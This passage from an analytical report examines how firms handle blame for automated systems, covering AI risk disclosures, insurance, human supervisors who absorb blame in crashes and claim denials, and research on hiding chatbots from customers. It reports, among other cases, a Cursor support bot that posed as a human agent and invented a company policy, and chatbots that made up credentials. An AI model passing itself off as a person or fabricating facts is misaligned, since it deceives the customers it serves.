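Legal advice may explain part of the delay. Redesigning a product during a lawsuit gives the other side evidence that the old design was defective, so lawyers recommend thinking carefully before making a change. When the German beauty clinic quickly repaired its chatbot, which had invented specialist titles, the court treated the repair as proof that the clinic could control the system. A deployer that expects a long case therefore has some reason to leave a faulty chatbot alone or switch it off altogether, since either may be safer in court than fixing it.

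### What companies tell investors

American public companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual report, the Form 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

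Larger companies mention AI risk more. Vien's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a 'material risk'* (2025) reports a count by the Conference Board, a business research group, in which the share of S&P 500 firms disclosing an AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 and 72% in 2025. PR Newswire's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026) gives a later Conference Board figure of 83% for 2025. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes a similar rise after 2023 among large European companies.

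In the 2025 count, 38% of S&P 500 firms named damage to their reputation as an AI risk, more than named any other. This looks like good evidence that they expect blame, though they write little about it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues coded the AI sentences in 50 companies' reports by hand and found an average of 11 sentences per report on legal risks, 8 on competition and 2 on reputation. Many were boilerplate. The largest technology firms tended to attribute harms to other people's misuse of AI and rarely discussed their own part. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), from a law firm that represents investors, reports that only a handful of companies specifically discuss wrong AI output undermining customers' trust.

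These statements also protect companies from lawsuits. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to disclose, and a vague sentence about AI and reputation is an inexpensive way to reduce that danger. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of such statements "inherently defensive". A rise in disclosure is therefore better evidence that companies have more legal protection than that they are safer.

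A few statements mention safety costs. Cognizant, an IT services company, told investors that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias requires significant investment and could hurt its profit margins, but it gave no amount. Boards have added little AI expertise. The Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 directors with it rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with some technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%.

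### Bots that firms withdrew

Public embarrassment can end a deployment within days. In January 2024 the British arm of the parcel company DPD disabled the AI part of its customer-service chat after a customer got it to swear and write a poem about how bad the company was. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down its chatbot in 2023 after it gave weight-loss advice to people seeking help. The charity had already decided to close its staffed helpline and did not bring it back, which left users with neither service.

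Restaurants have been slower to give up on automation. In July 2024, McDonald's ended a trial with IBM of automated drive-through ordering in more than 100 restaurants, after customers had posted videos of absurd mistakes, but it said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future. Taco Bell had voice AI in more than 500 drive-throughs by August 2025, when clips of the system's failures, including an order for 18,000 cups of water, spread online. The chain said it would reconsider where to use the technology, since staff might do better at busy restaurants.

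In the same month, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot, after finding that it still needed the workers.

These cases do not clearly show that blame changed what firms did. A drive-through that gets orders wrong loses money even if nobody films it. The bank reversed its decision because of a staffing mistake and a dispute with a union, and customers' anger played little visible part. The list is also skewed, because newspapers report a bot that swears at customers but not a firm that quietly limits its bot to questions about opening hours and parcel tracking. Such limits may be the most common response to expected blame.

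### Driverless taxis

Marchant and Bazzi wrote in 2020 that manufacturers' worries about liability were among the greatest obstacles to faster deployment of self-driving cars. They describe a 2017 crash in San Francisco in which a motorcyclist hit a General Motors car that was driving itself. Police found the motorcyclist solely at fault, but the motorcyclist sued and GM settled. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if the car had been an ordinary one. GM may have feared bad publicity or a hostile jury, but the settlement terms were private, so outsiders can't tell how much that fear cost the company.

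At that time Waymo still had a person in the driver's seat of most of its cars. It has since removed the person and expanded to several cities without a general exemption from liability. Liability evidently did not stop the industry, though it may have slowed it.

Waymo also publishes its crash data and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. Whatever its motive, publishing the data makes the comparison easier for others to check, and independent researchers have confirmed a large safety advantage. Public fear could have encouraged the investment behind that record, but so could California's permit requirements or the need for a driverless car to handle every situation on its own. Looking only at the surviving operators also makes the industry's safety record look better than it is. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and GM stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024,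 the year after Cruise lost its permits because of a crash.

### Insurance as a price for blame

Most firms that deploy machines pay for expected blame through their insurance premiums. If insurers expect juries to be harsher on machines than on people, they charge more to cover machines, so a firm sees the cost before any accident happens. Insurance usually doesn't cover the loss of customers.

Some insurers have preferred to exclude AI risks rather than price them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims related to AI. Berkley's exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that point. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, made optional exclusions for generative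 AI available from January 2026. Insurers worry mainly that one widely used model could fail at thousands of customers at once, which would be harder to absorb than individual claims.

Other companies sell insurance for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for losses from these errors if the system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The policy would not cover losses from a chatbot that was always bad at refund questions, so a deployer has to test its system before insuring it.

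*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes firms safer. Insurance weakens a firm's incentive to be careful because the insurer pays for accidents. Insurers can offset this by making the firm bear part of each loss, charging careless firms more, requiring certain precautions, inspecting, and refusing to pay when a firm broke the rules. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have cut prices to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

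The worked example shows how much the insurance terms matter. Suppose that, at *m* = 1.44, an insurer charges 25% more than the expected penalty and lowers the premium as the firm gets safer.

| Firm's situation | Safety spending | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pays its own penalties | $12,000 | 0.83% |
| Insured, premium falls as safety rises | $13,420 | 0.75% |
| Insured, same premium whatever it does | Only what the insurer demands | Depends on those demands |
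| Excluded from cover, with only $250,000 to lose | $5,000 | 2.00% |

The last row shows why exclusions are a concern. A small firm that cannot lose more than $250,000 ignores any harm beyond that. Running the machine would cost it $40,000, while staff, whose accidents it also could not fully pay for, would cost $43,000. It therefore automates and has more accidents than it would with staff. An exclusion makes such a firm safer only if someone else, such as a landlord, a lender or a hospital it supplies, requires it to have insurance, in which case the exclusion stops it from automating.

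Trout finds that insurers can add least to safety when risks are small or when accidents hurt a firm's own customers, because those customers can already leave. They can add more when catastrophes could hurt strangers, since firms may be unable to pay for the damage and tend to be overconfident. By that reasoning, insurers would do little to improve an airline's chatbot but might do more for driverless taxis. The article itself applies the reasoning to the largest AI developers, and recommends requiring them to buy cover from a specialised insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research.

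### The missing study

No published study links measured public blame to what a deployer spends on safety. Vignette experiments measure only blame. Liability studies measure patents, product launches or research budgets, almost always at manufacturers. The CT study comes closest because it follows the buyers of a machine, but it infers public alarm from news coverage and surveys taken around the time, and it has no comparison with human error.

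A study could close the gap by following several hundred hospitals, credit unions or regional airlines, some with automated customer service and some with staff. Researchers would survey the public in each area several times a year, asking half the respondents to judge a failure by a machine and the other half to judge the same failure by an employee. The difference would give a local estimate of the extra blame that machines receive. The researchers would then wait for widely reported failures elsewhere. How much coverage a failure gets in an area depends partly on luck, such as whether a flood or an election fills the news that day, and economists have used the same kind of luck to study disaster relief. If blame rose more in areas where the story happened to get more coverage, the researchers could compare what deployers did there with what deployers did in the other areas.

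Researchers studying how firms react to blame would have to record separately what each firm spends on testing and monitoring, what share of customers' requests the machine handles alone, and how disclaimers and supplier contracts change. They would also have to count failures, since a firm can spend a lot on monitoring that catches nothing. Spending would be the hardest figure to get because companies rarely publish it. Insurers that sell AI cover ask applicants how they test and supervise their systems, so the application files might be the best place to start.

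## Human supervisors and reviewers who take the blame

A firm that expects blame for its machine's failures can hire a human supervisor instead of improving the machine. In the worked example, a supervisor who cost $2,000 prevented no accidents but took half the blame, which saved the firm more than $2,000. Real supervisors work in test cars, control rooms and insurance offices. Some have taken a great deal of blame, while others have given their employers little protection.

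### Elish's argument

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest an automated system can end up protecting it by taking the blame for its failures, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her main evidence comes from accidents at a nuclear plant and on an airliner.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators had no direct gauge for the water level, so they judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

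In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The plane lost lift and began to fall. Air soon met the wings at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model.

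Elish argues that control had moved to the machine while responsibility stayed with the person. An American aviation rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, if the autopilot does so and the plane still crashes, the failure must be the pilot's.

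Elish also describes a case where the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician a reading of no dose. The press blamed the computer. The story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that operators are most at risk of blame just after a single, heavily publicised accident.

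Elish's evidence is mainly headlines and official reports, and she sets legal liability aside. Headlines can show that the press blamed operators, but not that the companies suffered less as a result. The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, so the dispute is over how much of the blame they deserved. Elish does not claim that companies plan to shift blame this way, and on her account a crumple zone can form unintentionally.

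### The crash in Tempe

Elish opens her article with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, and expects the safety driver to become a crumple zone. Federal investigators finished their work after she wrote. Their final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the car hit Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board.)

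| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", discarding her past movements at each switch | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
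| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes the wheel | Begins to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Their software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to expect them.

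The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records showed that the phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez's lawyers later said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another phone.

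The investigators also criticised Uber. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed every driver but seldom watched the recordings, even though its few checks had caught 18 drivers using phones. Nobody appears to have looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

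Prosecutors charged only the driver, Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county, whose attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). Polk's one-page letter gives no reasons. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out alone.

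Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could have stopped the car, while the operators at Three Mile Island could hardly have known how to stop their reactor. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, and they do it worse when the machine is more reliable.

It is unclear how much Vasquez protected Uber. The company avoided prosecution, but it still reached a settlement, and its testing in Arizona ended. She could shield it far less from a claim for damages than from a criminal charge, because she was doing the company's work and a civil court would probably have treated her carelessness as Uber's.

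### A jury that blamed the driver and the firm

Tesla's customers also supervise its Autopilot, but they are not employees, so the company is not automatically liable for their carelessness. That should make them better at protecting it from blame. In April 2019 George McGee's Model S ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled, but Tesla went to trial, and in August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

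The table shows how the driver affected what Tesla owed. The jury valued the parents' suffering at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Angulo's full award is calculated from the $23.1 million that Tesla owes him.

| Award | Full amount | Driver's 67% | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0m | $39.5m | $19.5m |
| Angulo | $70.0m | $46.9m | $23.1m |
| Punitive damages | $200.0m | – | $200.0m |
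| Total | $329.0m | $86.4m | $242.6m |

The jury found the driver, McGee, twice as much to blame as Tesla, which reduced Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation by $86.4 million. The punitive damages were not reduced, because they punished Tesla for its own conduct. Tesla therefore owes a total of almost twice the $129 million.

According to the defence firm WSHB, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot could be switched on where it was unsafe and did too little to check that the driver was watching, and that Tesla's marketing promised more than the system could do. On that theory, Tesla should have designed against driver distraction, so proof that McGee was distracted did not clear the company. Tesla answered that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, according to CarComplaints' article *Benavides v. Tesla*.

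Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the jury cleared the company in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. The claim in that case was the driver's own, whereas Benavides Leon was a bystander who had never agreed to supervise anything. Jurors who wanted to compensate her family fully could not do so by blaming McGee alone. Two trials are too few to show whether the innocent victim or the evidence about the design made the difference.

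In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court applied that limit to Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

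Tesla and Uber could both have checked whether the driver was paying attention, and investigators or plaintiffs faulted both for doing too little. But a jury heard two weeks of evidence about Tesla's choices, while Uber settled its civil case before it reached a jury. Blaming a distracted driver probably protects a firm best when nobody examines how the firm planned for distraction. Avery's mock jurors, who put most of the fault on drivers after a handoff, read short accounts with no evidence about that planning.

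### Doctors who sign refusals

In an office, a reviewer's signature may matter more for compliance than for blame, since many American states require a doctor to take part when a health insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing such refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Software had flagged claims for tests that were not on an approved list for the patient's diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

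ProPublica relied on internal documents and former employees. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting software that helped it pay doctors faster for routine tests, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case go ahead. The ruling means those claims could succeed if the allegations are true, but it does not decide whether they are.

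UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth that November, alleging that it let the tool override doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides staff and that medical directors make the coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed.

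The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate for refusals, is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 99.8%. It does suggest that the company's own reviewers missed errors that others could see.

The doctors who reviewed cases for the insurers seem to have absorbed very little blame, as the headlines and lawsuits named the companies instead. This fits Elish's account of the Therac-25, since the harm emerged as a pattern after months of inquiry, with no single accident to tie to one doctor. The record of 1.2 seconds per case also implicates whoever organised the work.

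### Measuring what a person contributes

Managers often call somebody responsible because of their job title. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, separate this role responsibility from causal responsibility, which is the person's influence on what happens. They developed a measure of causal responsibility, mainly with autonomous weapons in mind, and concluded that people often have little of it even when they keep major functions.

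The measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain something is. Let *Y* be the machine's output and *X* the person's action. Then

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the person's action, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. If the person always does what the machine indicates, nothing remains uncertain and the result is 0. If the person's action has no connection with the machine's output, the result is 1.

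If a machine recommends refusing half of all claims, a reviewer who overrules it in 5% of cases, equally often in both directions, scores about 0.29, while one who overrules it in 1% of cases scores 0.08.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor in each of 30 milk containers alerts the control room when the container is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. Flushing that container ruins the milk and costs about 5,040 shekels. The operator can walk over and look inside first, but the 15-minute delay costs about 750 shekels if the alert was right.

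Each container sends 4.8 correct alerts a day, so only about one alert in 3,900 is false. The operator correctly remembers which containers are full about 90% of the time. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, there is a 99.8% chance that the container is empty. Obeying the alert then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking it. The best operator therefore always obeys, and the operator's measured responsibility is zero.

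The researchers then described such a mistake, one that had ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk, to five people at the factory. The control-room operator thought the worker had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. Five people are too few to generalise from, but the managers' judgement was as far from the calculation as it could be.

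The supervisor complained that the worker should have called to ask. The researchers' calculations leave out that option, but including it would not change much. A call before every flush would save about 1.3 shekels per alert on average, and the factory gets about 144 alerts a day. The worker's judgement would be worth using if the sensors were worse. With the same costs and the same memory, a suspicious alert would be worth checking if more than about one in 61 were false.

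A reviewer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum, on this measure. The measure shows whether a person has any independent influence, but not whether that influence does good. It also assumes stable conditions and ignores time pressure, so it suits a case like a milk sensor better than one like a car crash.

### Telling a supervisor from a blame absorber

Four things help show whether a person could have prevented a failure: how long they had to act, what they knew, whether they could overrule the machine, and how often they did. The table compares the cases on the first three.

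| Person | Time | Information | Power to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Hours | No direct gauge of the water level | Limited |
| Air France pilots | About four minutes | Contradictory warnings | Full |
| Tempe safety driver | Two to four seconds, if attentive | Clear view of the road, but almost no warning | Full |
| Cigna doctors, as reported | 1.2 seconds | Patient's file unopened | Full on paper |
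| Cheese factory operator | Enough to check, at a cost | Memory, right 90% of the time | Full |

Formal authority to overrule a machine can mean little if people are penalized for using it. A naviHealth employee who could depart from the prediction by no more than 1% would have had almost no power.

The rate at which a reviewer overrules a machine is easy to collect but easy to misread, because it doesn't show what share of the machine's mistakes the reviewer caught. A reviewer who overrules the machine in 40 of 10,000 cases may have caught every mistake if the machine made 40, but at most a fifth of them if it made 200. A firm can estimate the share caught by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. It can also vary the time allowed per case to see whether that share changes.

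### Whether oversight catches errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee these algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies assign them. They follow the algorithms' bad advice, override good advice, and can make the results less fair. Green also argues that promising human review makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets its buyers and makers shift responsibility to front-line staff. He proposes that agencies prove that oversight works before they adopt a system that depends on it.

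Later experiments mostly support the doubts about supervisors' ability to catch machine errors. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. They were free to disagree with the suggestions. Inexperienced readers gave the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

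Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, a person working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most likely to improve safety on tasks the machine does poorly, where firms are least likely to want to use it.

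Supervisors can still be useful despite that average. If a reviewer handles unusual cases better than the system does, it can help to send the reviewer only those cases. Uber's later changes also show that a firm can improve supervision. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for a few seconds. The NTSB thought these measures began to address the problem. They are a better guide to supervision than the arrangement that failed, though nobody has reported how many crashes they prevented.

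### Laws that require a person

Firms also keep people involved in decisions because the law requires it. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary unless a licensed doctor or other qualified professional, not an AI system, makes that judgment. The European Union's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and European regulators have said that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from that rule. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

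Courts have sometimes rejected a firm's claim that a human made the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the decisions. The court found that this review was not much more than symbolic, treated the decisions as automated, and ordered Uber to explain them to the drivers. The nominal review did not help Uber in that case, and it gave the drivers' lawyers something to challenge.

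Laws that require human review of automated decisions can still lead to decisions that no one has properly reviewed. A firm that needs a signature has a reason to spend as little as possible on getting it, and outsiders can't tell from the signature whether anyone read the file.

### Evidence of a firm's motive

None of these cases proves that a firm kept a person in order to shift blame. Uber's conduct is ambiguous. Its decision to cut the crew from two drivers to one is consistent with wanting only a scapegoat, since one driver could take the blame as well as two. But Uber said it made the cut to run more cars, and saving money would explain the cut just as well. Uber also gave its drivers at least three weeks of training, which they would not have needed if their only role was to take the blame.

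The strongest evidence that a firm keeps reviewers to take the blame would be records showing that it tested them, learned that they caught almost nothing, had no legal duty to employ them, and kept them anyway without changing the job. Emails that discuss reviewers as protection against lawsuits would also help, as would a pattern of disciplining reviewers for errors that the firm's own targets made unavoidable. Contracts matter too, because a firm that hires supervisors through a contractor and makes the contractor cover any claims avoids paying for their mistakes.

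Changes in liability law could reveal many firms' motives for employing human supervisors. If a state made deployers fully liable regardless of what a supervisor did, firms would no longer benefit from supervisors who only absorbed damages, and would benefit more from those who prevented accidents. Researchers could compare staffing before and after the change with staffing in neighbouring states, and separately count the errors that supervisors caught. Firms that dropped supervisors who had caught few errors would appear to have employed them for protection from liability. A firm might also keep an ineffective supervisor to reassure customers, so researchers would need to check whether it told customers about the role.

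## Whether firms hide automation

A firm can also hide its use of a machine. In the worked example, the firm gained by doing this as long as the chance of discovery after an accident stayed below 21%. That result assumes the public blames firms more for a machine's failures than for a person's. If customers forgive algorithms more readily than people, as several marketing experiments found, the firm gains by disclosing the machine.

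In Texas McCombs' *Sorry, Siri*, Raji Srinivasan, who ran some of those experiments, advises companies that have made an embarrassing error to publicise that it was "the fault of an algorithm and not a person". Following this advice is honest only when an algorithm really was at fault. A manager who wrote a harsh refund policy can also blame "the system", and customers can rarely check whether this is true.

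Many customers prefer dealing with people, so a firm may want its chatbot to pass for an employee while everything goes well. After a mistake, the same firm may want customers to know that the chatbot is an algorithm.

### What firms lose by disclosing

The best-known evidence comes from sales calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they identified themselves as chatbots before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

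Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, ended the call sooner and thought the caller was less knowledgeable. Disclosing the machine later in the call reduced the loss of sales. Luo's university publicised the study under the headline *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot*.

A later field experiment found a much smaller loss. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied calls from a chatbot dispatcher to 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine. Much of the difference between the two results may be because the drivers probably wanted the work, while few people want an unexpected sales call about a financial product. The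 earlier experiment also measured purchases rather than responses.

Adding interjections and filler words made the YunYou drivers over 5.6% more likely to respond and over 10.1% more likely to say they would take the order. Xu and colleagues report that these features still helped when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine, and that the platform has been adopting them. A firm can therefore obey a disclosure rule and recover some of the loss from disclosure by making its machine sound human. But people may then be less forgiving after a failure, since giving the algorithm a human name removed the leniency it otherwise received in Srinivasan and Abi's experiment.

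Disclosing AI use also cost creators money on Kickstarter, a website where people fund creative projects. In August 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to explain how they used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that used AI with other projects before and after the change. They estimated that the policy cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. The losses were smaller when creators' statements were detailed and credible, and larger when they were very upbeat.

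The Kickstarter estimate is uncertain for two reasons. Opinion may have turned against AI-made art during the same months for other reasons, which would look like an effect of the policy. Wang and Liang also identified AI projects by keyword search, which likely missed creators who used AI without mentioning it.

Disclosing AI use also lowers trust in the person or firm that discloses it. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell by 16% among students who learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that a person had reviewed the AI's work. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* attributes the loss to doubts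 about whether people who use AI are behaving typically, showing commitment and being authentic.

Those participants expected human work. People who already assume they are using software seem not to mind a label. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a banner identifying a chat system as AI did not detectably change how people rated it. Only labels that warned of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, lowered trust, and the drop was slight. So a rule requiring a plain label would probably do a firm little harm where customers can already tell they are using software, but more where customers mistake its machine for an employee.

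### Apologies written by a machine

Sales calls involve no failure. In *When customers know it's AI*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to failure by testing replies to complaints. They showed 180 users of food-delivery apps in China and Britain real complaints, from a missing straw to a customer who vomited after a meal. Each complaint came with either the restaurant's own reply or one written by AI. Participants rated the reply, learned who had written it, and rated it again.

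Before the reveal, participants were more satisfied with the AI's replies. The apology satisfied 66% of them when AI had written it and 55% when a person had, and the compensation satisfied 70% and 58% respectively. The AI had an advantage because it could offer refunds and free meals that no restaurant had to provide. Several of the restaurants' own replies were defensive, and one tried to excuse the quality of its sushi by saying it was handmade.

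The researchers' before-and-after tests give little support to their conclusion that customers react badly when an AI shows empathy in an upsetting case. Of 16 comparisons, five were statistically significant, and four of those concerned replies written by people. Satisfaction with the human apologies rose once participants knew a person had written them, while ratings of the AI's apologies did not reliably change. A restaurant that used AI for such replies would mainly have missed out on this increase, rather than been rated lower for using a machine.

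### Disclosure compared with exposure

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further when somebody else reveals the use of AI. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. That depends on how likely exposure is. If a firm would lose a share *D* of its business by disclosing and a share *E* if exposed, hiding loses it less business on average when the chance of exposure is below *D*/*E*.

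The table applies this to three of the experiments. The losses from disclosure are measured, and the losses from exposure are assumptions.

| Setting | Loss from disclosing | Assumed loss if exposed | Hiding pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales calls (Luo and colleagues) | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Graphic design (Ober) | 20% | 30% | 67% |
| Calls to truck drivers (Xu and colleagues) | 11% | 100% | 11% |

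On these figures, the company making sales calls would hide its chatbot even if it were more likely than not to be exposed and would then lose every sale. A larger firm could lose more than that, because people who learn that a bank's caller was a bot might also move their savings.

None of these studies measured what happens when a hidden machine fails and customers then learn it was a machine. The doubled penalty in the worked example is a guess, and an experiment could provide a better estimate. Participants would read about a lost booking caused by an employee, by a bot that the customer knew was a bot, or by a bot that the customer thought was an employee until a newspaper exposed it.

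A firm whose machine has failed in public can still try to blame someone else. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) showed 586 Americans a news story about an airline's chatbot failure, then a statement from the airline blaming customers for misusing the chatbot. When the statement expressed sympathy, the airline's reputation averaged about 4.3 out of 7, regardless of whom the story had blamed. Without sympathy, it averaged 3.96 when the story had also blamed customers and 3.46 when it had blamed somebody else. Every participant saw the airline deny responsibility, so the experiment cannot show that denial works better than an honest apology.

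### Hidden bots and hidden workers

Hidden automation is sometimes discovered. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched computers. A support agent called Sam, which was actually a bot, told one of them by email that this was company policy, but no such policy existed. Customers announced on Reddit and Hacker News that they were cancelling. One of Cursor's founders apologised and said the company would label its AI replies from then on. The company kept growing very quickly that year, so the episode probably did it little harm.

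By January 2023, the technology news site CNET had published 77 articles written with AI under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers could learn that software was involved only by opening a note attached to the byline. The website Futurism drew attention to the practice, which led CNET to review the articles and correct 41 of them for errors that readers had not blamed on anybody.

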